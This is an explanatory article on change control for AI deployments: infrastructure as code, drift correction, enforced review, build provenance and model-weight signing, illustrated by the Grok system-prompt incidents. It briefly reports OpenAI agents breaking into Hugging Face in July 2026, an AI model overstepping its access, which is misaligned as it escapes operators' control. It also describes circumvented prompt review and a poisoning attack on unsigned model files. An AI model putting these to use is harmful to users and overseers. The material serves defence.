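# Immutable infrastructure, infrastructure as code and break-glass access in AI deployments

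## What makes up an AI deployment and who can change it

Infrastructure as code, immutable infrastructure and break-glass access are practices for controlling changes to live computer systems. Under infrastructure as code, engineers describe servers, networks, permissions and settings in files, and software makes the real systems match the files. Under immutable infrastructure, nobody edits a running server. To change anything, engineers build a new server image and replace the old servers with copies of it. Break-glass access, named after fire alarms behind a pane of glass, lets people bypass the normal controls in an emergency, and it has its own limits and records.

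Operators of ordinary web services developed these practices first. Operators of AI services use them for production systems, which are the live systems that serve users rather than those used for testing or research. They want to reduce mistakes and prevent unauthorized changes to a model or its instructions. How much the practices help depends on what can be changed and how many people can change it.

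### What runs when a chatbot answers

The model is a file containing a very long list of numbers, called the model weights. Training produces these numbers, and they store whatever the model has learned. To run the model, serving software loads the file onto specialised chips, usually graphics processors (GPUs), and computes a reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The operator also writes a system prompt, which the software places before every conversation. It contains standing instructions about the assistant's name, its tone and the subjects it should avoid. Safety filters score the user's messages and the model's replies for danger, and block those that score too high.

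A popular service needs many servers, so the system has to choose one for each request. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (Ranganathan, Zhang and Wu, 2025) describes how this works at Microsoft. A gateway receives the request, and a load balancer passes it to a server, where the serving software runs the model. The load balancer continually checks which servers are healthy and have spare GPU capacity, and chooses from those. Operators use routing rules to control where it sends requests.

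All of this belongs to the data plane, the part that answers user requests. The control plane is the systems that manage the servers. *Control planes and data planes*, a guide from Amazon's cloud business, AWS, traces the terms to network routers, where the data plane moves packets of data by rules that the control plane creates and distributes. In an AI service, the control plane starts and stops servers and distributes weights, settings and routing rules. It also has more components than the data plane. AWS's *Static stability* treats control planes as more likely to fail than data planes, so the company's engineers design the data plane to keep running with the configuration it already has. With that design, users may not notice a broken control plane for some time, but they may notice misuse immediately because a single control plane command can reach every server.

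A hypothetical company runs its chat assistant on 400 servers. Each server starts from the same software image (a packaged copy of the operating system and the serving software) and loads the same weights file. The deployment has one system prompt, one safety filter threshold and one routing table. Initially, 140 engineers can log in to any server or the control plane and change anything there.

| Part | In the example | What a change could do |
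|---|---|---|
| Model weights | One file, the same on every server | A different file is a different model, with different knowledge and different refusals |
| Software image | One image for all servers | Faulty code garbles or slows the answers of an unchanged model |
| System prompt | One text before every conversation | One added sentence alters tone, topics or quality for every user |
| Safety-filter threshold | The filter blocks anything that scores 0.80 or more, on a scale from 0 to 1 | At 0.99 most harmful requests pass; at 0.10 the filter blocks harmless ones |
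| Routing table | Ordinary conversations go to 360 servers, very long ones to the other 40 | Conversations reach servers with the wrong settings, or too many reach too few |
| Servers | 400 | With half of them gone, users wait or get errors |
| Control plane | One system that manages all 400 | One command alters or stops everything |

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes several of these things happening in August and early September 2025, when Claude models gave some users worse answers. Anthropic traced the decline to three infrastructure faults. A routing fault sent about 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to servers meant for much longer conversations. After engineers made a routine load-balancing change, the share rose, reaching 16% in the worst hour two days later. A wrong setting on another group of servers occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English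 questions. New code for choosing the next token triggered a hidden compiler bug that could exclude the most probable token.

The system prompt is just as sensitive. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* describes a line that engineers added in April 2026 to the prompt of Claude Code, the company's programming tool, telling the model to keep its replies short. Several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. After users complained, the engineers ran a broader set of tests, found a 3% drop on one of them and withdrew the line four days after its release. A caching bug from the same spring had got past several human and automated code reviews as well as automated tests. These changes were all authorised, so review alone can't be expected to make changes safe. Unauthorised changes also happen, as when someone altered the system prompt of xAI's chatbot Grok in 2025.

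### Honest mistakes and unauthorised changes

An engineer at the invented company who means to restart four servers but types a pattern that matches all 400 has made an honest mistake. An employee who raises the filter threshold to 0.99 as a favour to a friend has made an unauthorised change, and so has an attacker who uses an engineer's stolen credentials to add a line to the system prompt.

*Zero Touch Prod* (Czapiński and Wolafka, 2019), by two Google engineers, argues for restricting access using three scenarios: two accidents and one deliberate attack. In one accident, an engineer means to shut down an idle group of servers for maintenance but shuts down a busy group because of a typo or the wrong terminal window. In the other, an engineer writes a quick script to delete old data without having anyone review it, and a wildcard error makes it run on every machine at once. In the attack,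 a malicious engineer, or someone with an engineer's credentials, takes the service down.

Broad login rights make all of these possible, as *Design for Least Privilege*, a chapter by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues in a Google book on security and reliability, explains. People who log in to a server usually get a command line, which lets them do nearly everything the operating system can do. Most of the tasks they log in for are narrow, such as installing a package, editing a configuration file or restarting a program. Someone who only needs to restart a program can therefore also delete the data, even by accident. A thief who takes over the account gets the same powers. Logging is a limited safeguard, because a log entry that someone opened a session does not show what they did in it, and the chapter warns that a knowledgeable insider can easily get around many tools that record sessions.

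The remedies for mistakes and theft partly overlap. A confirmation prompt such as "Restart all 400 servers?" will stop most honest engineers from making a mistake, but it won't stop a thief. Requiring a second person's approval helps against both, as long as that person reads what they approve. Removing unneeded login rights also helps against both, and how much it helps depends partly on how many are removed.

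### How the risk grows with the number of people

Suppose that each of *n* people with access has the same probability *p* of making a serious mistake in some period, and that their mistakes are independent. One person gets through the period without a serious mistake with probability 1 − *p*. All of them do so with probability (1 − *p*)^*n*. The probability of at least one serious mistake is therefore

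1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*

Czapiński and Wolafka set *p*, the chance that one person makes a mistake that leads to a major outage, at 0.1%. They estimated that a healthy on-call team needs 14 people, so the chance that at least one of them makes such a mistake is 1 − 0.999^14, or about 1.4%. With 100 services and a separate team for each, 1,400 people have dangerous access, and the chance rises to 1 − 0.999^1400, or about 75%. For the invented company's 140 engineers, it is about 13%.

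When *p* is small, the formula is very close to 1 − e^(−*np*), so only the product of *n* and *p* matters. Cutting the number of people with access to a tenth therefore has the same effect as making each person ten times less likely to slip. With 1,400 people at 0.1% each, either step lowers the chance of at least one slip from 75% to 13%. Withdrawing access is much easier than making people ten times as careful.

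Czapiński and Wolafka assumed the 0.1% figure as an illustration. They did not say what period it covers, and a 0.1% risk per day is much greater than a 0.1% risk over a career. The calculation still shows how a risk too small to notice in one team becomes likely across a large company.

People's mistakes are also unlikely to be independent. Colleagues read the same misleading dashboard, copy the same faulty command from the same instructions and get tired during the same long outage. When mistakes cluster like this, the chance of at least one is lower than the formula gives. In the extreme case, where either all 1,400 people make a mistake or none do, it is only 0.1%. The expected number of mistakes is still *np*, which is 1.4 here, so periods with mistakes are rarer but have many more mistakes in each. Dependence can also spread mistakes out so that two rarely fall in the same period, which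 raises the chance of at least one above 75%.

The same formula works for theft if *p* is the chance that an attacker obtains a given person's credentials. These thefts are also unlikely to be independent, because one phishing campaign can target a whole company. An attacker may need only one set of credentials with broad rights.

### How often people and changes cause outages

Published figures for human error run from a few percent of outages to nearly all of them, mostly because researchers count different things.

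The high figure comes from *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026), which reports on a survey of operators by the Uptime Institute, a data-centre industry body, in February and March 2026. Of 220 respondents, 92% said that human error had contributed at least slightly to their significant outages of the past three years, and about three in ten called it a major contributor. In a related question with 199 answers, 59% named staff who failed to follow procedures. Among 74 operators with major system or software outages, 51% put configuration or change management among the most common causes; for network outages it was 41% of 122. Respondents could pick up to three causes. The answers rely on recollection and cover cooling and power as well as software, and "at least slightly" includes minor contributions. Donnellan and colleagues generally treat human error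 as a contributing factor and not a root cause, since a bad update may come from a software defect, a wrong change or a failed test.

Ranganathan and colleagues studied all 156 high-severity incidents on Microsoft's model-serving platform from April to June 2025 and attributed only 4% to "operational failures". About 60% were failures of the serving software (mainly timeouts and exhausted resources), 20% were infrastructure failures and 16% were model configuration failures. Engineers manually assigned each incident one root cause, and a second labelling of 31 incidents agreed with the first about 90% of the time.

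The 4% is a poor measure of human error, though. That category includes badly set alerts and trouble during rollouts, but misconfigured deployment templates count as infrastructure failures, and wrong or missing request headers count as model configuration failures. Adding the templates to the model configuration failures gives about 33 incidents, or 21%. Even so, timeouts, exhausted resources and sudden slowdowns in the serving software made up about 45% of all incidents, and removing engineers' access does not prevent timeouts.

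An older sample from the same company gives similar results. In *An Empirical Study of Production Incidents in Generative AI Cloud Services*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2025) classified high-severity incidents between June 2020 and February 2024 by cause. The classification was done by hand, with close agreement between two labellers. Infrastructure accounted for 27.2%, configuration for 24.5%, code bugs for 21.5%, customers' incorrect use for 14.1% and operation errors for 12.7%. Chen and colleagues say that human mistakes are typically behind the operation errors and the plain misconfigurations (13.1% of the total), which together make up about a quarter of the incidents. Microsoft's policy was to withhold the counts, so outsiders cannot tell how precise the percentages are.

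Google's public incident reports support the same conclusion, but the evidence is weaker. *Linking Software Changes to Incident Reports* (Bunschoten, 2025), a bachelor's thesis at Delft University of Technology, collected 979 reports and kept the 258 that mentioned a root cause. Overload was the largest group, with 57 reports. Code defects accounted for 53 and configuration errors for 44 (17%), while 56 reports were too vague to classify. Bunschoten labelled only 50 of the reports by hand, alone, and used a language model to classify the other 208 without training it on examples of the categories. The model was 88% accurate against the hand labels, but Bunschoten had also used those labels to choose the classifier's wording, so this figure may overstate its accuracy.

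The use of automatic labels is another reason to read the Delft percentages as rough proportions. In *Leveraging LLMs for Structured Information Extraction and Analysis from Cloud Incident Reports*, Chu, Ilager and colleagues (2026) tested six language models on 95 reports from Microsoft's Azure cloud. The models matched the human root-cause category only 53% to 74% of the time, depending on model and prompt. The categories differ from those in the Delft thesis, so the two results are not strictly comparable. Chu and colleagues also found that Google's public reports lack detailed root causes, which fits with Bunschoten having to discard almost three quarters of them.

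Tighter access control would prevent or reduce the severity of only some of the outages that people cause. After classifying its internal outage reviews, Google estimated that Zero Touch Production could have prevented or made less severe about 13% of the outages in scope. Zero Touch Production requires every change to go through automation, advance checks by software or audited break-glass access. Czapiński and Wolafka gave neither the sample size nor the criteria for "in scope", but they said that the savings were well above the cost of adoption.

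These numbers concern mistakes far more than misuse. The Microsoft and Delft studies have no category for unauthorised changes, and Uptime's respondents mention cyberattacks only as causes of outages. If someone quietly raises the filter threshold on the invented assistant from 0.80 to 0.99, all 400 servers keep answering, so there is no outage to count.

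## Infrastructure as code: describing a deployment in reviewed files

Infrastructure as code lets the company catch that edit, because software compares the live threshold with the value in the files. Engineers keep the files under version control, which stores every past version and records who changed what. The configuration in the files is called the desired state, and any difference between it and what is running is called drift.

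A file for the invented assistant might look like this. The format is made up, but real ones are similar.

```
assistant:
  servers: 400
  image: serving-v212
  weights: assistant-v7
  system_prompt: prompts/assistant.txt
  safety_filter:
    block_at_or_above: 0.80
  routing:
    ordinary_conversations: 360 servers
    very_long_conversations: 40 servers
```

### From an edit to a running change

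Suppose the filter blocks too many harmless medical questions, and the safety team wants to raise the threshold to 0.85. An engineer changes one line in a working copy and asks to merge the change into the main version. Automated checks confirm that the file is well formed and the threshold is between 0 and 1. A colleague reads the edit and approves it.

Software then compares the approved file with the live system and works out which actions would make the two agree. Users of Terraform, a common tool for this job, call the list of actions a plan. Here it is short:

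```
change  safety_filter.block_at_or_above   0.80 -> 0.85
0 to create, 1 to change, 0 to delete
```

Finally, the tool applies the plan by sending commands to the control plane. It helps if reviewers see the plan as well as the edit, since a one-line edit can lead to hundreds of actions. The live system may also change after the review but before the tool applies the plan, so Terraform lets engineers save a plan and apply exactly that one.

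Terraform computes a plan from the configuration files, the live system and a state file, which records the objects it has created, their identifiers and their last known settings. Suppose an engineer deletes the routing rule for very long conversations from the configuration. The live system still has that rule, and may also have one that another team made by hand. Neither is in the configuration, but Terraform deletes only the first, because only the first is in its state file. If someone loses the state file, Terraform has no record of having built anything and may try to build a second set of 400 servers.

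The actions should also be idempotent, meaning that doing one twice has the same result as doing it once. Setting a threshold to 0.85 is idempotent, but raising it by 0.05 is not, because if the network fails halfway and the software tries again, the threshold may rise by 0.10. This matters in practice because automation retries often. Rahman and colleagues include idempotency problems as a category in their classification of configuration defects, which *A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code* (2025) set out to replicate.

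### Finding drift and correcting it

Now an employee skips all of this, logs in to the control plane and sets the threshold to 0.99. The configuration still has 0.80.

| Moment | Configuration file | State file | Live servers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the hand edit | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| After the hand edit | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| The tool rereads the servers | 0.80 | 0.99 | 0.99 |
| Either: engineers revert the edit | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
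| Or: engineers adopt the edit | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

Engineers can revert the edit by applying the existing file again, or adopt it by changing the file to 0.99 and putting that change through review like any other. Adoption is sometimes the better choice because some hand edits are good repairs that an engineer made during an outage, and reverting one without checking brings the outage back.

How long the wrong threshold stays live depends on when the tool runs. Terraform runs on command, as does Ansible, which configures the software on servers. If the company runs its tool only on Mondays, an edit made on Tuesday lasts six days. Other tools run a reconciliation loop, in which they repeatedly compare the actual state with the desired state, correct any differences, and wait. Puppet, another server configuration tool, does this every half hour by default. With a five-minute loop, a hand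 edit lasts at most about five minutes, or half that on average if edits come at random times, plus the time the correction takes.

Kubernetes, which runs programs across many machines, continually corrects the live system to match a desired state stored in its own database. If someone edits that database by hand, Kubernetes will carry out the edit even if nobody reviewed it. Operators therefore also use a tool such as Argo CD or Flux to continually compare the database with the reviewed files.

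Continuous correction can undo emergency fixes. If an engineer moves traffic away from broken servers by hand during an outage, the loop may move it back a few minutes later, so teams need a way to pause the loop. Continuous correction also lets a faulty edit that gets through review reach production without anyone looking at a plan. Some teams instead run the comparison on a schedule and alert a person without changing anything.

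The loop is weaker as a defence against attackers, because an attacker with enough rights over the control plane can stop it or repeat the edit after each correction. Neither kind of tool can find drift in a setting that isn't in the files.

### Why prompts belong in the files

A bad system prompt, filter setting or routing rule can do as much harm as a bad software image, as Anthropic's incidents showed. The system prompt should therefore go through the same slower process as server changes, rather than sit on an administration page where product staff can change it in seconds. Tech Policy Press' *Making AI Safe Requires More Than Constraining Its Instructions* notes that prompt changes can have large effects quickly, and cites as an example OpenAI's edits to GPT-4o's prompt after users complained that the model flattered them.

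Prompts are harder to review than server settings. A reviewer can usually work out what "servers: 400" will do, but the effect of an English sentence may depend on the model, the phrasing, the length of the conversation and the other safeguards, so Tech Policy Press warns against judging a prompt by its text alone. A pipeline for prompts therefore needs to run the model on test conversations before anyone approves an edit. These tests can still miss problems, as happened with the line about short replies that Anthropic had tested for weeks.

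### The Grok incidents

xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had two unapproved changes to the system prompt of its chatbot Grok within three months.

In February 2025, users on X noticed a new instruction in Grok's prompt: "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation". As Nolan (2025) reported in *xAI chief engineer blames former OpenAI employee after Grok blocks results*, xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin confirmed the change and blamed "an employee pushing a change to the prompt that they thought would help". The employee had not asked anyone for confirmation. Babuschkin said the employee had come from OpenAI and had not yet absorbed xAI's culture, and that Musk was not involved. He also said that the company had reverted the line as soon as people pointed it out and that the system was working as it should.

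That last claim is only partly convincing. The open prompt did help expose the change, since users could read it and did. But one employee had added an instruction to the start of every conversation without a second person's approval, and outsiders found it before the company acted.

The second change came on 14 May 2025. Grok's account on X began bringing up claims of "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) describes users who asked about a photograph of a dog or a baseball player's performance and got replies about the same claims. When users objected, Grok apologised and often returned to the subject immediately. The behaviour lasted for several hours, according to Platformer's *Great Replacement Grok and the age of adversarial AI*.

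xAI published its explanation on X the next day, and VentureBeat's *Elon Musk's xAI tries to explain Grok's South African race relations freakout* reproduces the text. At about 3:15 in the morning, Pacific time, someone had made an "unauthorized modification" to the prompt of the Grok response bot, directing it to give a specific answer on a political topic. The company wrote: "Our existing code review process for prompt changes was circumvented in this incident." It promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised extra checks so that employees "can't modify the prompt without review", and a team on duty around the clock for bad answers that automated systems miss. It did not name the person or explain how the change got past review.

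A day after the edit, Grok also cast doubt on the number of Jews murdered in the Holocaust. The Decoder suggests that this was a side effect, because the altered prompt reportedly told Grok to distrust "mainstream narratives" in general. The evidence for that wording is Grok's own account of its prompt, which is weak, and xAI had not confirmed the link. If The Decoder is right, an instruction about one topic affected Grok's answers on another, and a reviewer reading the prompt might easily have missed that risk.

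### What happened to xAI's promise

Even after xAI began publishing Grok's system prompt, the public copy did not always match the one in use. On 7 July 2025 another change led Grok to post antisemitic replies, some with unprompted Nazi references. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025) reports that xAI attributed this to an update in an "upstream code path" and said it had since removed the outdated code responsible. The company quoted the instructions it blamed, including one telling Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that this sentence did not appear anywhere in the history of the published prompts. xAI was updating the public copy by hand, and Willison recommended updating it automatically with every deployment.

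The public files were a description that someone had to remember to update, not the desired state, so nothing would flag a difference between them and production. The July failure also shows why a company has to review the code that assembles the prompt as well as the prompt file. Reviewers who look only at the file will not see a paragraph that code adds just before the text reaches the model.

Later sources differ on which developers publish their system prompts. In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025) counted two of eight developers, Anthropic and xAI, as doing so. xAI's collection then covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X and others. By late April 2026, Willison described Anthropic as the only major lab that publishes the prompts of its chat products. xAI may have changed its practice, or Willison may not have counted xAI. The Future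 of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) praises Anthropic for publishing its prompts and lists no progress of any kind for xAI.

There is less evidence about the promise of stricter review. The *Frontier Artificial Intelligence Framework* (xAI, 2026) lists system prompts among the company's safeguards against misuse, and commits xAI to role-based access and to monitoring public comments on X for signs of trouble. It has no rule on who may change a prompt or who must approve the change.

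A company can also steer a chatbot in ways that prompt review does not cover. The Decoder reports tests from April 2025 in which Grok no longer named Musk and Trump as major sources of disinformation, although xAI said the prompt had not changed. The outlet inferred that xAI might be using other methods, such as further training. Chatbot answers vary, so a handful of tests cannot confirm this. But new weights can change a model's answers while the prompt stays the same, which is a good reason for the company's file to name the version of the weights too.

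### Review as a custom and review that permissions enforce

xAI had a review process in May 2025, and someone got around it. In many companies review is a custom: the policy requires a second person, but engineers' accounts can still write to production directly. This works as long as everyone knows the rule, remembers it at three in the morning and wants to follow it. It does nothing about a thief.

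To enforce review, a company has to remove engineers' write access to the live system. At the invented company, none of the 140 engineers would be able to change the live prompt or threshold directly. Only the deployment pipeline's account could, and the pipeline would deploy only from the main version of the files. Engineers could still propose changes, but the version-control system would block any merge that lacked approval from someone other than the author, so no engineer could put a bad prompt live alone.

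The first section's formula also gives the gain against stolen credentials. With a 0.1% chance of theft for each of the 140 engineers, an attacker who needs only one account succeeds about 13% of the time. An attacker who needs two accounts, one to propose the edit and one to approve it, must get at least two sets. The chance of that is

1 − 0.999^140 − 140 × 0.001 × 0.999^139 ≈ 0.9%

So the second approval cuts the risk by a factor of about fifteen. The real gain is probably smaller, because thefts are rarely independent and because an attacker with a single account can propose a harmless-looking edit that a real engineer might approve.

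Enforcement also has to cover the systems that carry it out. An administrator who can switch off the approval rule can merge changes alone. Someone who can edit the pipeline's instructions without review can make it deploy something other than the approved files, and anyone who steals the pipeline's credentials can make any change to production that the pipeline can. Signatures that tie what runs to what reviewers approved, covered in the next section, help with part of this.

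### OpenAI's account of its research systems

OpenAI's *Securing Research Infrastructure for Advanced AI* (June 2024) provides a useful public example of enforced configuration at an AI developer. It describes the supercomputers on which the company trained its models, not the production systems that serve ChatGPT. The main worry was theft of unreleased weights.

OpenAI's infrastructure teams defined infrastructure configuration in code. More than one person had to approve each merge to the deployment branch, the version of the code that the pipeline deploys. The pipeline enforced the expected configuration on every infrastructure change, usually several times a day. The company limited who could create, start or open these pipelines, because they hold secrets, and restricted access to the machines that run them. A separate service, AccessManager, handled people's requests for access to sensitive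 resources.

If enforcement came only with each change, a hand edit could have lasted for hours until the next change. Correction would then be slower than with a five-minute loop, but much faster than waiting for someone to notice. OpenAI also wrote that research sometimes makes exceptions vital, with other controls to compensate. It did not give a number for how often it granted exceptions, and the whole account is the company's own description.

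After the July 2026 incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing models, OpenAI paused some uses of frontier models in its research clusters, specifically runs that could execute code. It also raised its security standards there, at what it called great cost and delay to research. SecurityWeek reports that OpenAI paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and required workloads with untrusted or model-written code to run inside stronger sandboxes, which are sealed-off environments. These measures isolate programs while they run. They complement the 2024 rules on who can change the configuration, since a program that breaks out of its environment may be able to change settings without proposing an edit.

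### Secrets, unread approvals and deletions

Putting a deployment into files can expose its secrets. Configuration often needs passwords and access keys, and the easiest way to supply them is to type them into a file, where everyone who can read the file can see them. Deleting a password later does not help much, because version control keeps the old copy, so the company has to change the password. The usual remedy is to put only the secret's name in the file and have the software fetch the value from a protected store.

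State files can leak the same secrets even when the configuration doesn't contain them. If the tool creates a database and generates its password, it may record that password in the state file as plain text. The file also lists the identifier of every object in the deployment. So a company should restrict access to the state file more tightly than access to the configuration, although engineers who think of it as a by-product may leave it in shared storage. Write access is dangerous too, because someone who alters the file can make the tool lose track of servers or delete them.

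Review fails when the reviewer clicks "approve" without reading. Suppose reviewers properly read half of all changes and catch 80% of the faults in those. They then catch 40% of all faults and approve the other 60%. Long plans make this worse, since one deletion is easy to miss among several hundred harmless updates. Automated rules can do some of the checking. For example, the invented company could reject any threshold outside 0.70 to 0.90, which would block 0.99 even if the reviewer missed it.

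The same automation that can rebuild 400 servers can delete them. Say an engineer tidies up the file by renaming `assistant` to `chat_assistant`. The edit looks cosmetic. But the state file lists an object called `assistant` that the configuration no longer contains, and the configuration contains a `chat_assistant` that the state file does not list. Unless the engineer declares that the two are the same, the plan is:

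```
400 to create, 0 to change, 400 to delete
```

If the tool deletes first, the service is down until the new servers have started and loaded the weights. This is as bad as the mistyped pattern that restarts every server, but here the tool shows a plan before it changes anything. To prevent the outage, somebody has to read the plan or a rule has to block it. A sensible rule would stop any plan that deletes more than, say, 20 servers until a second person confirms the number.

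### How often configuration code is faulty

Researchers have mostly studied open-source configuration scripts, mostly by counting "security smells". *Security Smells in Ansible and Chef Scripts* (2019) defines these as recurring coding patterns that indicate a security weakness and need further inspection. For example, a password typed into a script is a smell, but it may be a placeholder that protects nothing.

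*A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code* summarises the best-known count of smells, by Rahman and colleagues. They examined 15,232 scripts from 293 open-source repositories and found 21,201 occurrences of seven kinds of smell, about 1.4 per script. The seven kinds included hard-coded secrets and weak cryptography. Some occurrences went unfixed for as long as 98 months, even though people could read the files.

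*GLITCH* (Saavedra, 2022) examined a much larger collection of 196,755 scripts, with about 12.3 million lines, written for Ansible, Chef and Puppet. Earlier detectors each handled particular tools, whereas GLITCH translates every script into a common form and applies the same rules to all of them. It searched for nine kinds of smell and found each of them in all three datasets, so the problem is probably not specific to one tool.

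*A Defect Taxonomy for Infrastructure as Code* also cites Bessghaier and colleagues, who found quality problems other than security flaws in 74% of files and linked them to nearly four times more modifications. The problems may lead to more edits, or frequent editing may introduce more problems.

These figures don't measure rates of break-ins or outages. They also come from public code, and an AI company's private files may be better or worse. They suggest that settings can still be unsafe after they are moved into files. But files are searchable, so a scanner can check every setting in them before each merge, which is impossible with changes that people type into servers by hand.

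### Configuration code from language models

Language models now write a good deal of this code. *Deployability-Centric Infrastructure-as-Code Generation* (2025) tested whether models could write deployable templates for CloudFormation, AWS's infrastructure-as-code tool, in 153 realistic scenarios. On the first attempt, Claude 3.5 succeeded 30.2% of the time and Claude 3.7 26.8%. When the researchers fed the errors back and let the models retry up to 25 times, every model exceeded a 90% success rate and both Claude models reached 98%.

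Those models are several generations old, so their first-attempt figures are a poor guide to current ones. The jump after feedback is more interesting because it came from the process around the model. However, error messages only help the model fix templates that fail to deploy, and a template that leaves a storage area open to the whole internet deploys without any error.

*GenSIaC* (2025) addressed that gap by training models further on security weaknesses in configuration code. The models' F1 score for recognising weaknesses rose from 0.303 to 0.858. F1 is high only when a model finds most of the real weaknesses and most of its warnings are right. A model that scores 0.858 still misses some weaknesses, raises some false alarms or does both, so such a model is better as an extra reviewer than as the only one.

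More recent work separates these questions from the start. *Security-First Evaluation of Text-to-Terraform* (2026) examines how syntactic correctness relates to security in Terraform code from large and small models, and how repeated repair affects the results. *Compared to What?* (2026) objects that earlier studies counted the models' faults without counting people's. If a scanner reports eight problems for each object that a model configures, the model may be error-prone, it may have written more infrastructure in each file, or the scanner may flag almost any template. The paper proposes running human-written templates through the same tools for comparison. That comparison is more useful than the raw count to a company deciding whether to let a model draft its configuration, because the engineers who would otherwise write it also make mistakes, such as leaving passwords in files.

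## Build pipelines: checking that only approved software and weights run

Reviewers approve text, but the servers run a software image and a weights file, which reviewers can't check by reading. The invented company's configuration has the line `weights: assistant-v7`. Someone with write access to the storage system can replace that file with a different one of the same name, and the drift check won't detect the change because the name still matches. The deployment pipeline therefore has to identify each artifact by its contents and keep evidence of where it came from.

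### Hashes and signatures

A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short number of fixed length. SHA-256, a common one, produces 256 bits, which engineers usually write as 64 letters and digits. The same file always gives the same hash, and changing one character gives a completely different hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given file. If the configuration lists the hash of the approved weights, a server can hash the file it received and check that the two match.

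A hash doesn't show who made the file, though. Someone who can change both the file and the listed hash can replace the file and list the new hash. Digital signatures deal with this by using two keys, a private key that the signer keeps secret and a matching public key that anyone may have. Signing software combines the private key with the file's hash to make a signature, and anyone with the public key can check the signature against the file. Making a valid signature without the private key should be infeasible, so a valid signature shows that someone with access to the key signed this exact file. It doesn't show who that was or whether they had looked at the file.

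### From merged source to a running job

At the invented company, an engineer fixes a bug in the serving software and a colleague approves the merge. A build system fetches the merged source and the libraries it needs, and produces a new image, serving-v213. It should do this on a machine isolated from the engineers and from other builds, since anyone who can reach the machine during the build can change the image. The build system then hashes the image and signs a provenance record, which might look like this:

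```
artifact:        serving-v213, hash 9f3c...
source:          company/serving, main branch, revision 41b7...
dependencies:    37 libraries, each with its hash
built by:        release-builder
build settings:  release
signature:       release-builder's key
```

Before the image runs, a policy check compares this record with the company's rules and blocks the job if the record is missing or breaks a rule.

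Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg*, dated May 2024, describes a large working example of such a check. Borg is the system that starts programs across Google's machines. Google added the check to reduce insider risk, which it defines as covering both employees who abuse their access and outsiders who steal an employee's credentials. Lees and Chuvakin (2025) discuss Google's use of Binary Authorization more recently.

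| Question | Evidence | Google's default rule |
|---|---|---|
| Who built it? | The build system's signature on the provenance record | Google's build system must have produced a signed record |
| Which repository did the source come from? | The source line of the record | Engineers must be able to trace the image to readable source, which Google keeps for at least 18 months |
| Did a second person review the code? | The location of the source in the repository | The source must come from a defined location that code generally reaches only after review |
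| Did a second person review the settings? | The version history of the settings | Settings must go through the same review as code |

An approved image can still do harm if someone starts it with the safety filter switched off, so Google requires review before anyone changes a command-line option at deployment.

Each service at Google has an identity that gives it access to data. When someone submits a job, Borg's central controller runs the policy check before it issues the credentials for that identity. A job that fails the check doesn't start, even if the person who submitted it had permission to deploy. Changing a service's policy is a code change and needs review. At least once a day, another process checks for running jobs that no longer meet their policy and alerts the service's owners.

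The check can be looser for services without sensitive data, and engineers can override it in an emergency. Google says that some work doesn't suit human review before deployment, and one of its two examples is the iterative development of machine-learning code. It uses other controls for such work but doesn't say what they are. An AI developer has a lot of this kind of code, so it would have to decide when that code counts as production.

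### The SLSA levels

Google put the main ideas of Binary Authorization into an open specification called SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts). SLSA (2025) announced the current version, 1.2, in November of that year. The specification grades organisations on two separate scales, one for how they build software (defined on SLSA's *Build* page) and one for how they manage source code (defined on SLSA's *Source* page).

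| Level | Build | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | No requirements | No requirements |
| 1 | A provenance record exists, though it may lack a signature | The source is under version control |
| 2 | A hosted build platform creates and signs the record | The history is permanent, with a record of who made each change and how |
| 3 | Builds cannot influence one another or reach the signing key | The source system enforces the organisation's own rules |
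| 4 | Not defined | Two trusted people must agree to every change |

Build level 1 mainly catches mistakes, such as a release built from the wrong version, because anyone can forge an unsigned record. Level 2 protects against tampering after the build, and level 3 against tampering during it.

The core of SLSA's source level 4 is the invented company's rule that someone other than the author must approve each merge. Organisations can exempt trusted robots, and one of SLSA's examples is Dependabot, which proposes updates to outside libraries. The exemption saves a lot of tedious review, but if an attacker has poisoned a library, the poisoned version can be merged without anyone reviewing it.

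An artifact's build level doesn't cover the libraries inside it, so a serving image at build level 3 may contain a library at level 0. When version 1.2 came out, separate scales for dependencies and for the build environment were still in development.

### Weights as an artifact

Engineers can rebuild a software image from source, but model weights come from a long and expensive training run. Companies therefore store and copy the weights file, which gives an attacker more places to replace it.

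Weights files can also be hundreds of gigabytes, which makes hashing slow. If one processor core hashes 2 gigabytes a second, a 600-gigabyte file takes five minutes. The software can instead cut the file into 600 pieces of one gigabyte and hash them in parallel. Twenty cores finish in about 15 seconds if the storage can supply the data fast enough. Each hash takes 32 bytes, so the full list is about 19 kilobytes. The software then hashes the list to get the root hash. Changing one number in the weights changes the hash of its piece, which changes the list and therefore the root hash. *Signing ML Artifacts* (2025), from an industry group called the Coalition for Secure AI (CoSAI), recommends this approach for very large models. Hashing in pieces also lets a server that loads only part of a model check only that part.

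A model also needs configuration files and a tokenizer, the component that splits text into tokens. *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) describes a format that lists the hash of every file in the release and signs the whole list once. OpenSSF, a foundation for open-source security, reported in its *Case Study* (2025) that NVIDIA and Google had adopted the format for their public model collections by July 2025.

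The signature should cover everything in the release. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) demonstrates an attack that changes a model's templates and auxiliary files without touching the signed files. Signing the whole bundle and verifying it when the model runs prevents the attack, but according to the paper, this is rarely done in open model collections.

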